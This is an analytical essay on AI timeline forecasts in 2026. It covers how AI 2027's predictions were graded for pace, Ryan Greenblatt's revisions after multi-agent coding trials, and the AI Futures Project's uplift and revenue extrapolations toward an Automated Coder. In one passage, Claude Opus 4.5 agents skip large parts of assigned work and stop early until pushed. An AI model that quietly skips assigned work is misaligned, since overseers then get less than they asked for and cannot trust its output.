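The 65% in that comparison came from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February 2026. In this kind of grading, a forecaster writes a detailed scenario with dates and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates their pace relative to the scenario and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates to match.

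Forecasting from the scenario's grades doesn't require equations for how AI research works, so someone who distrusts the AI Futures Model and its 33 parameters might still accept the result. But the forecaster has to assume that the rest of the scenario will happen in the same order and at the same relative speed.

### Calculating the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo express the speed as a "pace of progress" multiplier. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as the scenario. For a single prediction,

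$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{time the scenario takes to reach a level}}{\text{time the world takes to reach it}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. Its valuation rose at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, depending on the day in June used, and Lifland later put the figure at 44%. A few months after the grading, he thought valuations were about on trend, because investors were valuing the leading companies at close to the $1 trillion that the scenario has for April 2026. Valuations jump whenever a company raises money, so the pace of this one metric is weak evidence by itself.

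Accuracy varied widely across the other metrics. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 also overestimated progress, expecting 88% by the end of the year, when the result was 81%.

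The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depended on which curve counted as the prediction. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model in which the Superhuman Coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the scenario's website. The difference between models is larger for later dates. In a run that matches the scenario's speed, the April 2025 model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the new model gives about a year. Grading the time horizon therefore also requires choosing a model, which makes the method less simple.

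### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

In February the AI Futures Project grouped its predictions into categories such as compute and revenue. Combining the categories gave a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the method, which the project summarized as roughly 65%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the 65% figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, and it was much less sure what AI companies would achieve with their compute than how much they would have.

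It was sensible not to count each prediction separately, because doing so would have hidden much of the delay in AI capabilities and revenue. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. If the seven compute predictions averaged a pace of exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 to produce the overall mean of 0.75.

The first grades covered events up to the end of 2025. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post saying newer data put the pace at about 75%. In August, the project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are combined.

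Each grade averages the pace since April 2025, so a rise means that recent events moved faster than the earlier average. If the pace averaged 65% of the scenario's speed up to the end of 2025 and 75% up to mid-August 2026, events between those dates moved at almost 90%. Some of the rise may come from changes in what the authors counted. In August they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had done well. They also began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public models and companies' internal models.

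*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside check written around the start of October 2025, found a smaller delay of about one month. Losing one month in six means events moved at about 83% of the scenario's pace, though the check covered only the predictions for mid-2025.

### What a 75% pace implies

The August post's footnotes show how the AI Futures Project turned the pace into a date for the Automated Coder (AC):

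$$2025.25+\frac{2027-2025.25}{0.75}\approx 2027.58$$

The calculation starts at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, when the scenario was published, and assumes that the scenario's AC arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 28, which moves the AC to about the beginning of August 2027, or "mid-2027" in the project's words. The same formula gives the dates below for other paces. The last column applies it to superintelligence, which the scenario reaches at the end of 2027.

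| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The scenario dates the superhuman coder (SC) to March 2027 and gives no separate date for the automated coder (AC), an easier milestone, so the start of 2027 is a reasonable choice for AC. Using March instead would make the projected date almost three months later at 75% of the scenario's pace.

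The February estimate used the AI Futures Model to adjust the stretched dates for slower growth in compute and staff. This moved the period between coding automation and superintelligence from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. The August formula has no such adjustment, which matters less for a date only a year away but makes the last column of the table more doubtful.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the AC one month earlier based on the August result. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, his median was then November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland helped grade the scenario, yet his median was almost two and a half years later than the date the grade implied.

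### Predictions without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace. They had expected companies to advertise AI agents as personal assistants that few people would use, and OpenAI launched one in July 2025 that fits the description. They had also expected coding agents to start working more like employees. This was fairly accurate, although, contrary to the scenario, people did not give them many of their instructions through Slack or Teams. Some of the other predictions were easy to get right. For example, the scenario's description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when it came out.

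AI 2027 was wrong about the race between companies. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but its authors estimated that the real leader was at most two months ahead. They had also expected the leader to use its best model internally for some time before releasing it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that customers now seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff did. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention this. It matters for the timeline because a company that releases its models quickly gains less of a private lead from using them for research.

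The authors thought their early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The mid-2026 section, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority, had not come true. The scenario was closer on the capability gap. It puts the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and versions of the August update put the real gap at four to seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

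The China prediction was graded by its original date. On a schedule slowed to 75% of the original pace, the events of mid-2026 would not be due until about the beginning of December, so August was too early to count them as a miss. But the slower schedule is based on AI progress, and a government could react to AI much earlier or later than it suggests. The method doesn't specify which of the scenario's political events should be delayed along with the technology.

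*AI 2027* was most wrong about public salience, the attention that ordinary people pay to AI. The survey chosen to measure it showed no progress, although the authors felt that people were paying much more attention to AI than a year before. A commenter on the forum copy of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that forecasters mostly notice the people who already react to AI news, and one author agreed that readers should trust the survey over his impressions if they knew nothing else. He also passed on a better objection, that public awareness does not make AI advance faster or slower. Public salience belongs in a grade of the whole scenario, but including it in the estimate of pace makes the dates later without good reason.

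### The dispute over research uplift

In spring 2026 a critic argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, which are only indirectly related to what AI can do in the real world. The critic wrote that the most important number in the scenario was how much AI speeds up AI software research, for which the authors had given themselves only 17%.

The 17% is the pace at which uplift grew relative to the scenario, although the critic at first took it for the level of uplift. About ten months after publication, uplift had reached the level that *AI 2027* had originally predicted for about seven weeks into the scenario. The authors have since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 because of a METR trial, published after they wrote the scenario, in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. By their new estimates,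 uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had once thought it was at the start of the year.

Kokotajlo replied that uplift was rising about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. If so, the world is behind the scenario by a fixed delay of about eight months, rather than moving at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. A fixed delay moves the AC from the start of 2027 to September 2027, while a constant 17% pace moves it to mid-2035. With a fixed delay, the measured pace would also rise to about 60% by the end of 2026, even though the delay would still be eight months.

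In February the authors could not show which description was right, because they had only METR's trial, a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2, and their own guesses. The critic was right that the headline figure gave little information about the quantity that matters most later in the scenario. But the 17% was still a poor basis for a forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in November, which rules out a constant 17% pace.

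The authors also replied that company revenue is fairly directly related to what AI can do in the real world, and that it had risen above the scenario's figures since the grading. The critic had cited a grade of 80% for revenue, but Lifland explained that this was the average of the grades for revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%. Later figures support them. The scenario has its leading company earning at a rate of $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had passed that rate by the third quarter.

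The critic accepted that these revenues were extraordinary for such a young technology, but found them low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores suggest, which could mean that businesses have trouble using it. Revenue is good evidence that AI has improved at more than tests, but weaker evidence about research uplift, because customers pay for many things that do not help design better models. The project acknowledged in August that revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins.

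### One multiplier and a feedback loop

In the later part of the scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It may seem that a single multiplier cannot describe such a process, but under one condition it can. Let *x* be the level of AI capability and *s*(*x*) the factor by which AI at that level speeds up progress. If progress without AI's help runs at a fraction *v* of the scenario's speed, then

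$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v\,s(x),\qquad t_2-t_1=\frac{1}{v}\int_{x_1}^{x_2}\frac{dx}{s(x)}$$

*x* is scaled so that, in the scenario, progress without AI's help has a speed of 1. The scenario therefore has a *v* of 1. If *v* is 0.75, every interval is a third longer, including those in which AI does most of the research. The method works as long as *v* stays constant and AI at each level speeds up research as much as it does in the scenario.

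The grades so far are only a weak test of the second condition. While *s* is close to 1, the observed pace depends almost entirely on *v* and would be nearly the same whatever value *s* takes at higher levels. As an invented example, suppose a stage takes 12 months in the scenario because AI makes progress four times as fast. If *v* is 0.75, the stage takes 16 months with that same speedup, 32 months if AI only doubles the speed of progress, and 8 months if AI makes progress eight times as fast. Grades given before the stage began would be the same in all three cases.

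At 75% of the scenario's pace, events in August 2026 had reached about April 2026 in the scenario, well before the part that skeptics dispute. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* accepted the story up to the end of 2026 but rejected it from Agent-2, the model of January 2027, onward. Events that match the scenario up to the end of 2026 are as consistent with this commenter's view as with the authors'. A second scenario could make the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 but put AC in January 2030. It would get the same 75%, and the formula would then put AC in mid-2031.

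The last steps of the scenario may depend on more than research speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines often expect a shortage of data from fields outside AI research to delay the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to TED-AI. If they are right, the time to coding automation could stretch by a third and the time to later steps by much more. The grade is therefore more useful for forecasting the AC, which was about a year away when the project made its August calculation, than for forecasting superintelligence.

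## Greenblatt's move to shorter timelines in April 2026

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a probability of about 25% that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He cut this to about 15% in August 2025, then raised it to a bit below 30% in April 2026, in his post for Redwood Research. The April estimate was slightly higher than the one from the start of 2025, even though fifteen months had passed without full automation and under three years remained instead of four.

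Greenblatt called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he thinks about them, even without new evidence. In the week before he published the post, further thought moved him toward later dates. Shortly before the post, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's April re-run, he gave a 25% chance of full automation by about mid-2028. In the post, he gave perhaps 26% by the end of 2028, so the date by which he expected a 25% chance had moved several months later. He still published exact figures because he expected rounding to the nearest 10% to make him slightly less accurate.

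In the post's appendix, Greenblatt also gave a median of early 2031 for parity in AI research, the point where a company would rather lose its researchers than return to the AI of 2020. Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was a year earlier than his. Greenblatt's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was the second half of 2034, about three and a half years after parity.

He also forecast when AI would reach parity with people in all the work of maintaining and improving AI's supply chain and winning wars, including mining, chip manufacturing, robotics and military strategy. This would require AI to run factories without people. His median was late 2034, close to his date for TED-AI, although the two milestones have different requirements. When a reader asked why the dates were close, he explained that the speed of progress determines which milestone comes first. If AI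 research accelerates sharply, TED-AI arrives before anyone can build enough robots. Otherwise, the robots may come first, controlled by AI that is still no better than many people at important skills.

### Software that AI can check for itself

Most of the revision came from software tasks that are easy to verify with few resources and need no ideas that aren't already on the internet. Greenblatt calls these ESNI tasks. AI is especially good at writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. It can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results from a command line.

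The AI begins by writing a set of tests or a benchmark. It then changes its program, runs the tests, fixes what fails and repeats this until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because the tests expose it. Several AIs can also write tests separately, so an error in one set is less likely to go unnoticed. The method works less well for software that is hard to build in small steps, such as systems that run on many machines at once.

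Greenblatt already knew that automatic checking makes a skill easier to train, but he had not properly allowed for how it also helps the AI while it does the job. He now suspects that this second benefit is larger. AI seems to do much worse when it can't easily check its own work, even if a company can score the task during training, and only somewhat worse again when the task is hard for anyone to check.

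### What happened in his trials

Greenblatt tested this with an orchestrator, a program he wrote to coordinate many AI agents on one job. He gave it two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labor. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program matched or beat a large closed-source product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked features. The other program looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

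Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance for the agents. He then had to remind them which measurements mattered, tell them to clean up their code, and push them to continue when they stopped before trying any serious improvement. Many of their mistakes would have been obvious to someone who barely knew the project, and he thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would help considerably.

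The agents got much less done on a research task, improving something that people had already optimized well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas, choosing which to pursue and deciding how long to spend on each, so they mostly made small adjustments. They also lost time waiting for experiments to finish. The tasks differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the agents accomplished at least ten times as much on the software.

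Greenblatt had more success with small AI safety projects. At first Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the work, which he fixed with better instructions and coordination. Its poor judgment then became the main obstacle. He partly made up for this by having the AI do everything more thoroughly, including many low-value tasks. With the AI, he completed stretches of work that would have taken a person from a day to a few weeks.

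These trials are suggestive, but nobody else can check them, because Greenblatt did not name the software projects and estimated the amount of work himself. Such estimates vary widely even when the code is public. For example, Greenblatt estimated that a C compiler Claude had written almost entirely on its own would have taken one person roughly a year. A critic in the forum discussion thought that Claude had avoided or copied the hard parts, and would say only that it had replaced more than a month of work.

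### An expected gap of 4 and an observed gap of 20

Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% time horizon on ESNI tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. In April he put the ratio at around 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible. At the pace he measured for 2025, the 2.3 doublings between 4 and 20 take about eight months, so AI was that much further ahead of METR's trend on ESNI tasks than he had expected. The trend itself was also rising faster than he had forecast.

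AI does worse on ordinary work at AI companies. There, Greenblatt estimated, the horizon is 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so his ratios imply roughly these horizons:

| Type of work | Ratio to METR's tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks inside an AI company | one-half to one-third | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's tasks | 1 | 12 hours |
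| ESNI tasks | 20 | 240 hours, or about six weeks |
| ESNI tasks, if the ratio is 100 | 100 | 1,200 hours, or about seven months |

A commenter on the forum copy questioned whether the long horizons measure what they seem to. They argued that a large team could probably finish one of these projects even if each person worked on it for only a few days, because each newcomer could pick a failing test, make it pass and leave. Measured by how long each worker needs to stay, the horizon might be a few days rather than many months. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that such a short horizon could matter more than it sounds, because AI that matched a series of people who each stayed a week might speed up AI research a great deal.

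### Why he moved the date of research automation

The simplest of Greenblatt's four reasons was that AI had done something difficult sooner than he expected, so he raised his estimate of its general ability and of what reinforcement learning (RL) can achieve. One reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. The reader argued that in the past, the hardest tasks usually needed the best ideas, but now that AI can finish enormous jobs by persistence, success at them is weaker evidence of good ideas. The reader added that AI companies still pay extreme premiums for people with research taste. This is a good objection to judging general ability by the size of a finished project, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also beaten Greenblatt's expectations on ordinary benchmarks.

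He also thought he had now seen superexponential growth, which he attributed to AI's ability to keep noticing and repairing its own mistakes. On ESNI tasks, this growth seemed to have begun earlier than his median guess. The relay argument weakens this evidence. If these projects are long only because they contain many short pieces, AI could suddenly start finishing very long ones without getting better at the months-long planning that research automation probably requires.

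Greenblatt had two other reasons. Very strong performance on checkable software might itself speed up AI research. And since simple tools were not enough to bring out these abilities, he concluded that companies were getting less from their existing models on large projects than he had assumed, so better instructions and coordination could produce gains without a new model. Separately, he expected a large increase in training compute during 2026. He had previously expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster.

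### From checkable software to research

According to Greenblatt, not much AI research is currently ESNI work. Building an efficient version of an experiment from an exact specification qualifies, as does making internal tools. Some experiments with prompts also qualify, if a good benchmark is cheap to run. Much of the work of making a full-scale training run more efficient doesn't qualify, because checking a change takes an expensive experiment. He was unsure about building the environments in which companies train models, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound and unclear how much harm flawed ones do.

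If a quarter of a company's research work is of this kind and AI makes it instant, the other three-quarters still takes as long as before, so research goes only a third faster. Greenblatt likewise expected a moderate speedup, after which companies would quickly run into some other bottleneck.

Greenblatt counted AI's poor taste and judgment as evidence against shortening his timelines, since they were improving much more slowly than its ability to act as an agent. He suspected that taste comes mostly from pretraining, which he thought was advancing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, although he expected pretraining to have an unusually good year. To use expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human experts, AI would need taste at least as good as theirs, which seemed at least several years away at the current rate. In the meantime, he thought AI might resemble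 very fast engineers with mediocre taste, carrying out months of work at a time while people supplied the ideas and some of the judgment.

Greenblatt gave a more optimistic argument in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in about August. He said AI research is "pretty verifiable" because companies can have a model practice on small versions of it, such as training a tiny language model on eight chips. The score on such a task shows when the model is halfway to its goal, while a mathematician trying to prove a theorem often can't tell. Improvements in machine learning also usually add up without interfering with each other.

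Patel objected that small exercises would not teach AI to come up with something like scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data and performance. Greenblatt thought machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. Scaling laws are easy to explain once someone has found them. He thought AI instead lacks intuition for the details of experiments. For example, he thought using RL to teach models to reason could have produced interesting results with a model as old as GPT-3 if researchers had got the details right.

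The August argument depends on skill carrying over from small experiments to large ones. Greenblatt expected this transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing". But in April he had thought that AI loses most of its advantage when it can't easily check its own work, which is often the case in research at an AI company. Practice on small models may improve an AI's guesses about a large run, but the AI still can't test those guesses by repeating the large run many times. He also said in the interview that AI could already match mediocre researchers, who are not much help.

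Wiblin raised a related doubt in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July. Coding takes up a shrinking share of staff time at AI companies as AI does more of it, and some of the long, messy projects that remain could be beyond AI for many years.

Later evidence favors Greenblatt's more optimistic view. According to Cotra's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. That speedup is far larger than the one-third gain in the example above. Outsiders can't yet tell whether AI's judgment improved or a huge volume of competent coding was enough, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that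 METR found most informative.

### The prediction for the end of 2026

Greenblatt predicted in April 2026 that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult ESNI tasks. He expected the 90% horizon to be closer to hours or days.

A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, a much larger ratio than a constant failure rate would produce. If an AI were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its 50% horizon would be only about 6.6 times its 90% horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.9)). A forum commenter suggested that some of these tasks must include a part that needs an idea or a judgment the AI can't supply, and Greenblatt agreed. If so, the AI won't succeed at those tasks by persisting longer.

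No benchmark tests the prediction directly, and the best models have already reached the top of METR's range. If the horizon on METR's tasks doubled every four months, it would be about 64 hours in December. A working year is 31 times that, and a decade is more than 300 times. The prediction can therefore be right only if the ratio has grown well beyond the 20 that Greenblatt estimated in April, though "years" would still fall within the range he thought plausible.

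AI recently completed a job of roughly this size. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so Claude could check the proof after each change. At 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need more than eight working years to read the original. The prediction looks right about the size of job that AI can sometimes complete, but one famous success can't show that AI completes half of such jobs.

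### Greenblatt's forecasts since then

These are the dates Greenblatt has given for full automation of AI research. He partly reconstructed the first row later.

| When | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2028 | January 2032 |
| Later in 2025 | July 2030 | January 2034 |
| April 2026, comment | mid-2028 | early 2031 |
| April 2026, post | about the end of 2028 | early 2031 or later |
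| About August 2026, interview | – | 2030 or 2031 |

The post's median is an inference from his date for parity, which is an easier milestone.

METR's trend explains only a small part of the three-year move between late 2025 and April 2026. A reader calculated that, if the trend up to Opus 4.6 continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in February 2029, about six months before the date in Greenblatt's August 2025 post. Greenblatt answered that he also expected faster progress, more help from AI in research and an earlier start to superexponential growth. He based those expectations on his reading of the ESNI results, so most of the revision depends on that reading.

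In the same discussion, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He expected an Automated Coder (AC) somewhat sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI somewhat later. By the August interview, his TED-AI forecast had become earlier. He gave a median of about 2033 for AI that beats people at any job it takes on, which is at least as demanding as TED-AI. He expected such AI within about a year of full automation, because automated research might produce four or five years of progress in one.

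All of these forecasts came before METR's November report. Greenblatt had written, in the title of a post that Wiblin lists among his sources, that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Claude Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. He estimated that AI sped up research labor by a factor of 1.7, a figure the AI Futures Project used in August. Cotra, whom he helped with the modeling, calculated from METR's findings that the factor at Anthropic might now be about 10. If Greenblatt accepts a figure close to that, it would meet his condition for shortening his timelines.

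Greenblatt has apparently not published a new dated probability since. Lifland and colleagues responded to the report within days by forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, three or four years before Greenblatt's last stated median for full automation. That median no longer reflects his views, so the gap between the two forecasts is not good evidence that they disagree.

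## Forecasting from coding speedup and revenue in August 2026

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed how it forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. Its model had estimated the effective compute an AC would need by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The project had earlier called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The August update added two more trends to extend to the AC, coding uplift and revenue. The project calls all three trends anchors.

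### The limits of time horizons

The project's main complaint was that nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo's requirement was one year of work, while Lifland's was 125 years. That gap is seven doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and forecasters disagree about how much superexponential growth would shorten it.

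The measurements were also getting worse. Most of the original tasks took METR's contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone.

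By June, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, for example, it chose poor measures of success. Making harder tests takes a lot of work, since timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

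METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, credited to The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace after METR's January re-estimate. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing power, but the November figure shows none yet.

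AI did much worse on METR's tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing an evaluation is ordinary work at an AI company, so a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of how much of a researcher's job AI could take over.

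The horizon also depends heavily on whose tasks are in the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace. Naam converted the estimates from another index rather than using METR measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But Greenblatt had put the gap between METR's tasks and company work at only two or three times, and a forecaster has to decide how large the gap is before naming the horizon an AC needs.

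### Extrapolating the speedup

The project's simplest replacement has three inputs: coding uplift today, the uplift at which an AC would exist, and a doubling time. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the gain from using AI, and assumes that this gain grows exponentially. If *U*₀ is the present uplift, *U*_AC the uplift at the AC and *T* the doubling time, the wait is

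$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, uplift at the AC at 20x, and the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1) at 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at the AC | Date of the AC |
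|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |

The 32x in the table is the median uplift at the AC in the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo expected the true figure to be lower, because a company can also use AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. Using 32x instead of 20x makes the forecast AC date less than four months later, whereas the disagreement about the required time horizon could shift it by more than two years. The shape of the curve also matters less than that disagreement, because only about four doublings remain. If each took 8% less time than the one before, the AC would arrive less than three months sooner.

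A large speedup doesn't necessarily mean a company could do without its engineers. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the speedup is 20x. But if the remaining 5% is deciding what to build, a company that dismissed its engineers would get nothing done. A reader made this objection in the comments at the AI Futures Project. One of the authors replied that AI is gradually taking on more of the work and will eventually do all of it, so the speedup is a fair proxy for how close that point is.

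The reader accepted some correlation but thought the proxy could err in either direction. Managers who can't code might get working software straight from AI well before engineers reach 32x, or the best engineers might pass 32x while managers still need them. The reader suggested looking at how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software. That would test the AC's definition more directly than uplift does, although small companies' products are much simpler than the systems used to train AI.

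The full model uses the same evidence in a more complicated way. It needs values for how much AI helps now, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how capable AI must be to do all of them alone. With the horizon or revenue anchor, extending the trend gives the required capability. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters the current doubling time and the model calculates the required capability from it. The doubling time shrinks as AI approaches the AC, because the few tasks left for people limit the speedup and AI is taking over those tasks too. A reader who looked up Kokotajlo's results on the model's website found a median of October 2027 for the uplift anchor, seven months earlier than the simple formula gives.

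### How much AI speeds up engineers now

Evidence on present uplift ranges from a slowdown to a fourfold speedup. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI in METR's trial of early-2025 AI. A slowdown makes uplift minus 1 negative, and doubling a negative number never makes it positive, so the exponential cannot have held that far back for those developers.

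METR's next study, from February 2026, found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. As the table shows, taking 1.04x literally would delay the AC by almost two years, so his forecast depends on METR being right about the bias. The direction of the bias is clear, but its size is hard to estimate because knowing how many developers stayed away isn't enough to work out how much AI sped them up.

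Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. The median answer was 1.25x in a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The gain, meaning the multiplier minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months. That is a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, so the doubling time was about two months.

The project considered that too fast to extrapolate because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. It therefore replaced the model's release date with the date when the trend would have reached the same capability, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months and implies that the model arrived about five and a half months ahead of trend. The correction is reasonable if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but if it was the start of a faster trend, the correction removes part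 of the acceleration the forecast is supposed to detect.

The AI Futures Project also acknowledges in a footnote that the Sonnet 4.5 respondents came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the Mythos Preview survey covered a different group, and that one figure is a median and the other a geometric mean. Heavy users probably gained more than their colleagues. If so, 1.25x was too high for Anthropic's staff as a whole in September, and the gain grew even faster than the surveys suggest.

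Kokotajlo argued that even if staff exaggerate, the trend holds as long as their bias hasn't grown much. This is right if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. But a growing bias would change the forecast a lot. For example, if 1.25x was accurate but staff with Mythos Preview were only twice as fast, the gain rose from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings instead of 3.6. On the corrected dates, each doubling then took more than six months, and the AC would arrive around November 2028.

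His own inputs are close to that reading. He didn't accept 4x as the current uplift, and he chose a doubling time of 5 months instead of 3.5, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed slower growth. An uplift of 1.25x in late September 2025 and 2x in mid-August 2026 would mean that the gain doubled twice, from 25% to 100%, in ten and a half months, or once every five months or so. The inputs are consistent with each other, but they imply that Anthropic's staff had started to overstate their speed by about a factor of two.

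Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research labor is compatible with Kokotajlo's 2x for coding, since AI helps more with code than with choosing experiments. The formula also partly explains why Greenblatt said a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. Starting from 4x, only 2.7 doublings remain, and at 3.5 months each they end in May 2027. He therefore treated the survey's figure as unproven, and the forecast depended on measuring the actual speedup. Anthropic's staff later reported about 12x.

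### Revenue

The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's annual revenue is an exponential function of its models' capability. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI:

$$R = R_0\times 10^{(\text{ECI}-\text{ECI}_0)/15}$$

In August the index was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an AC, and the function converts that revenue into a capability level.

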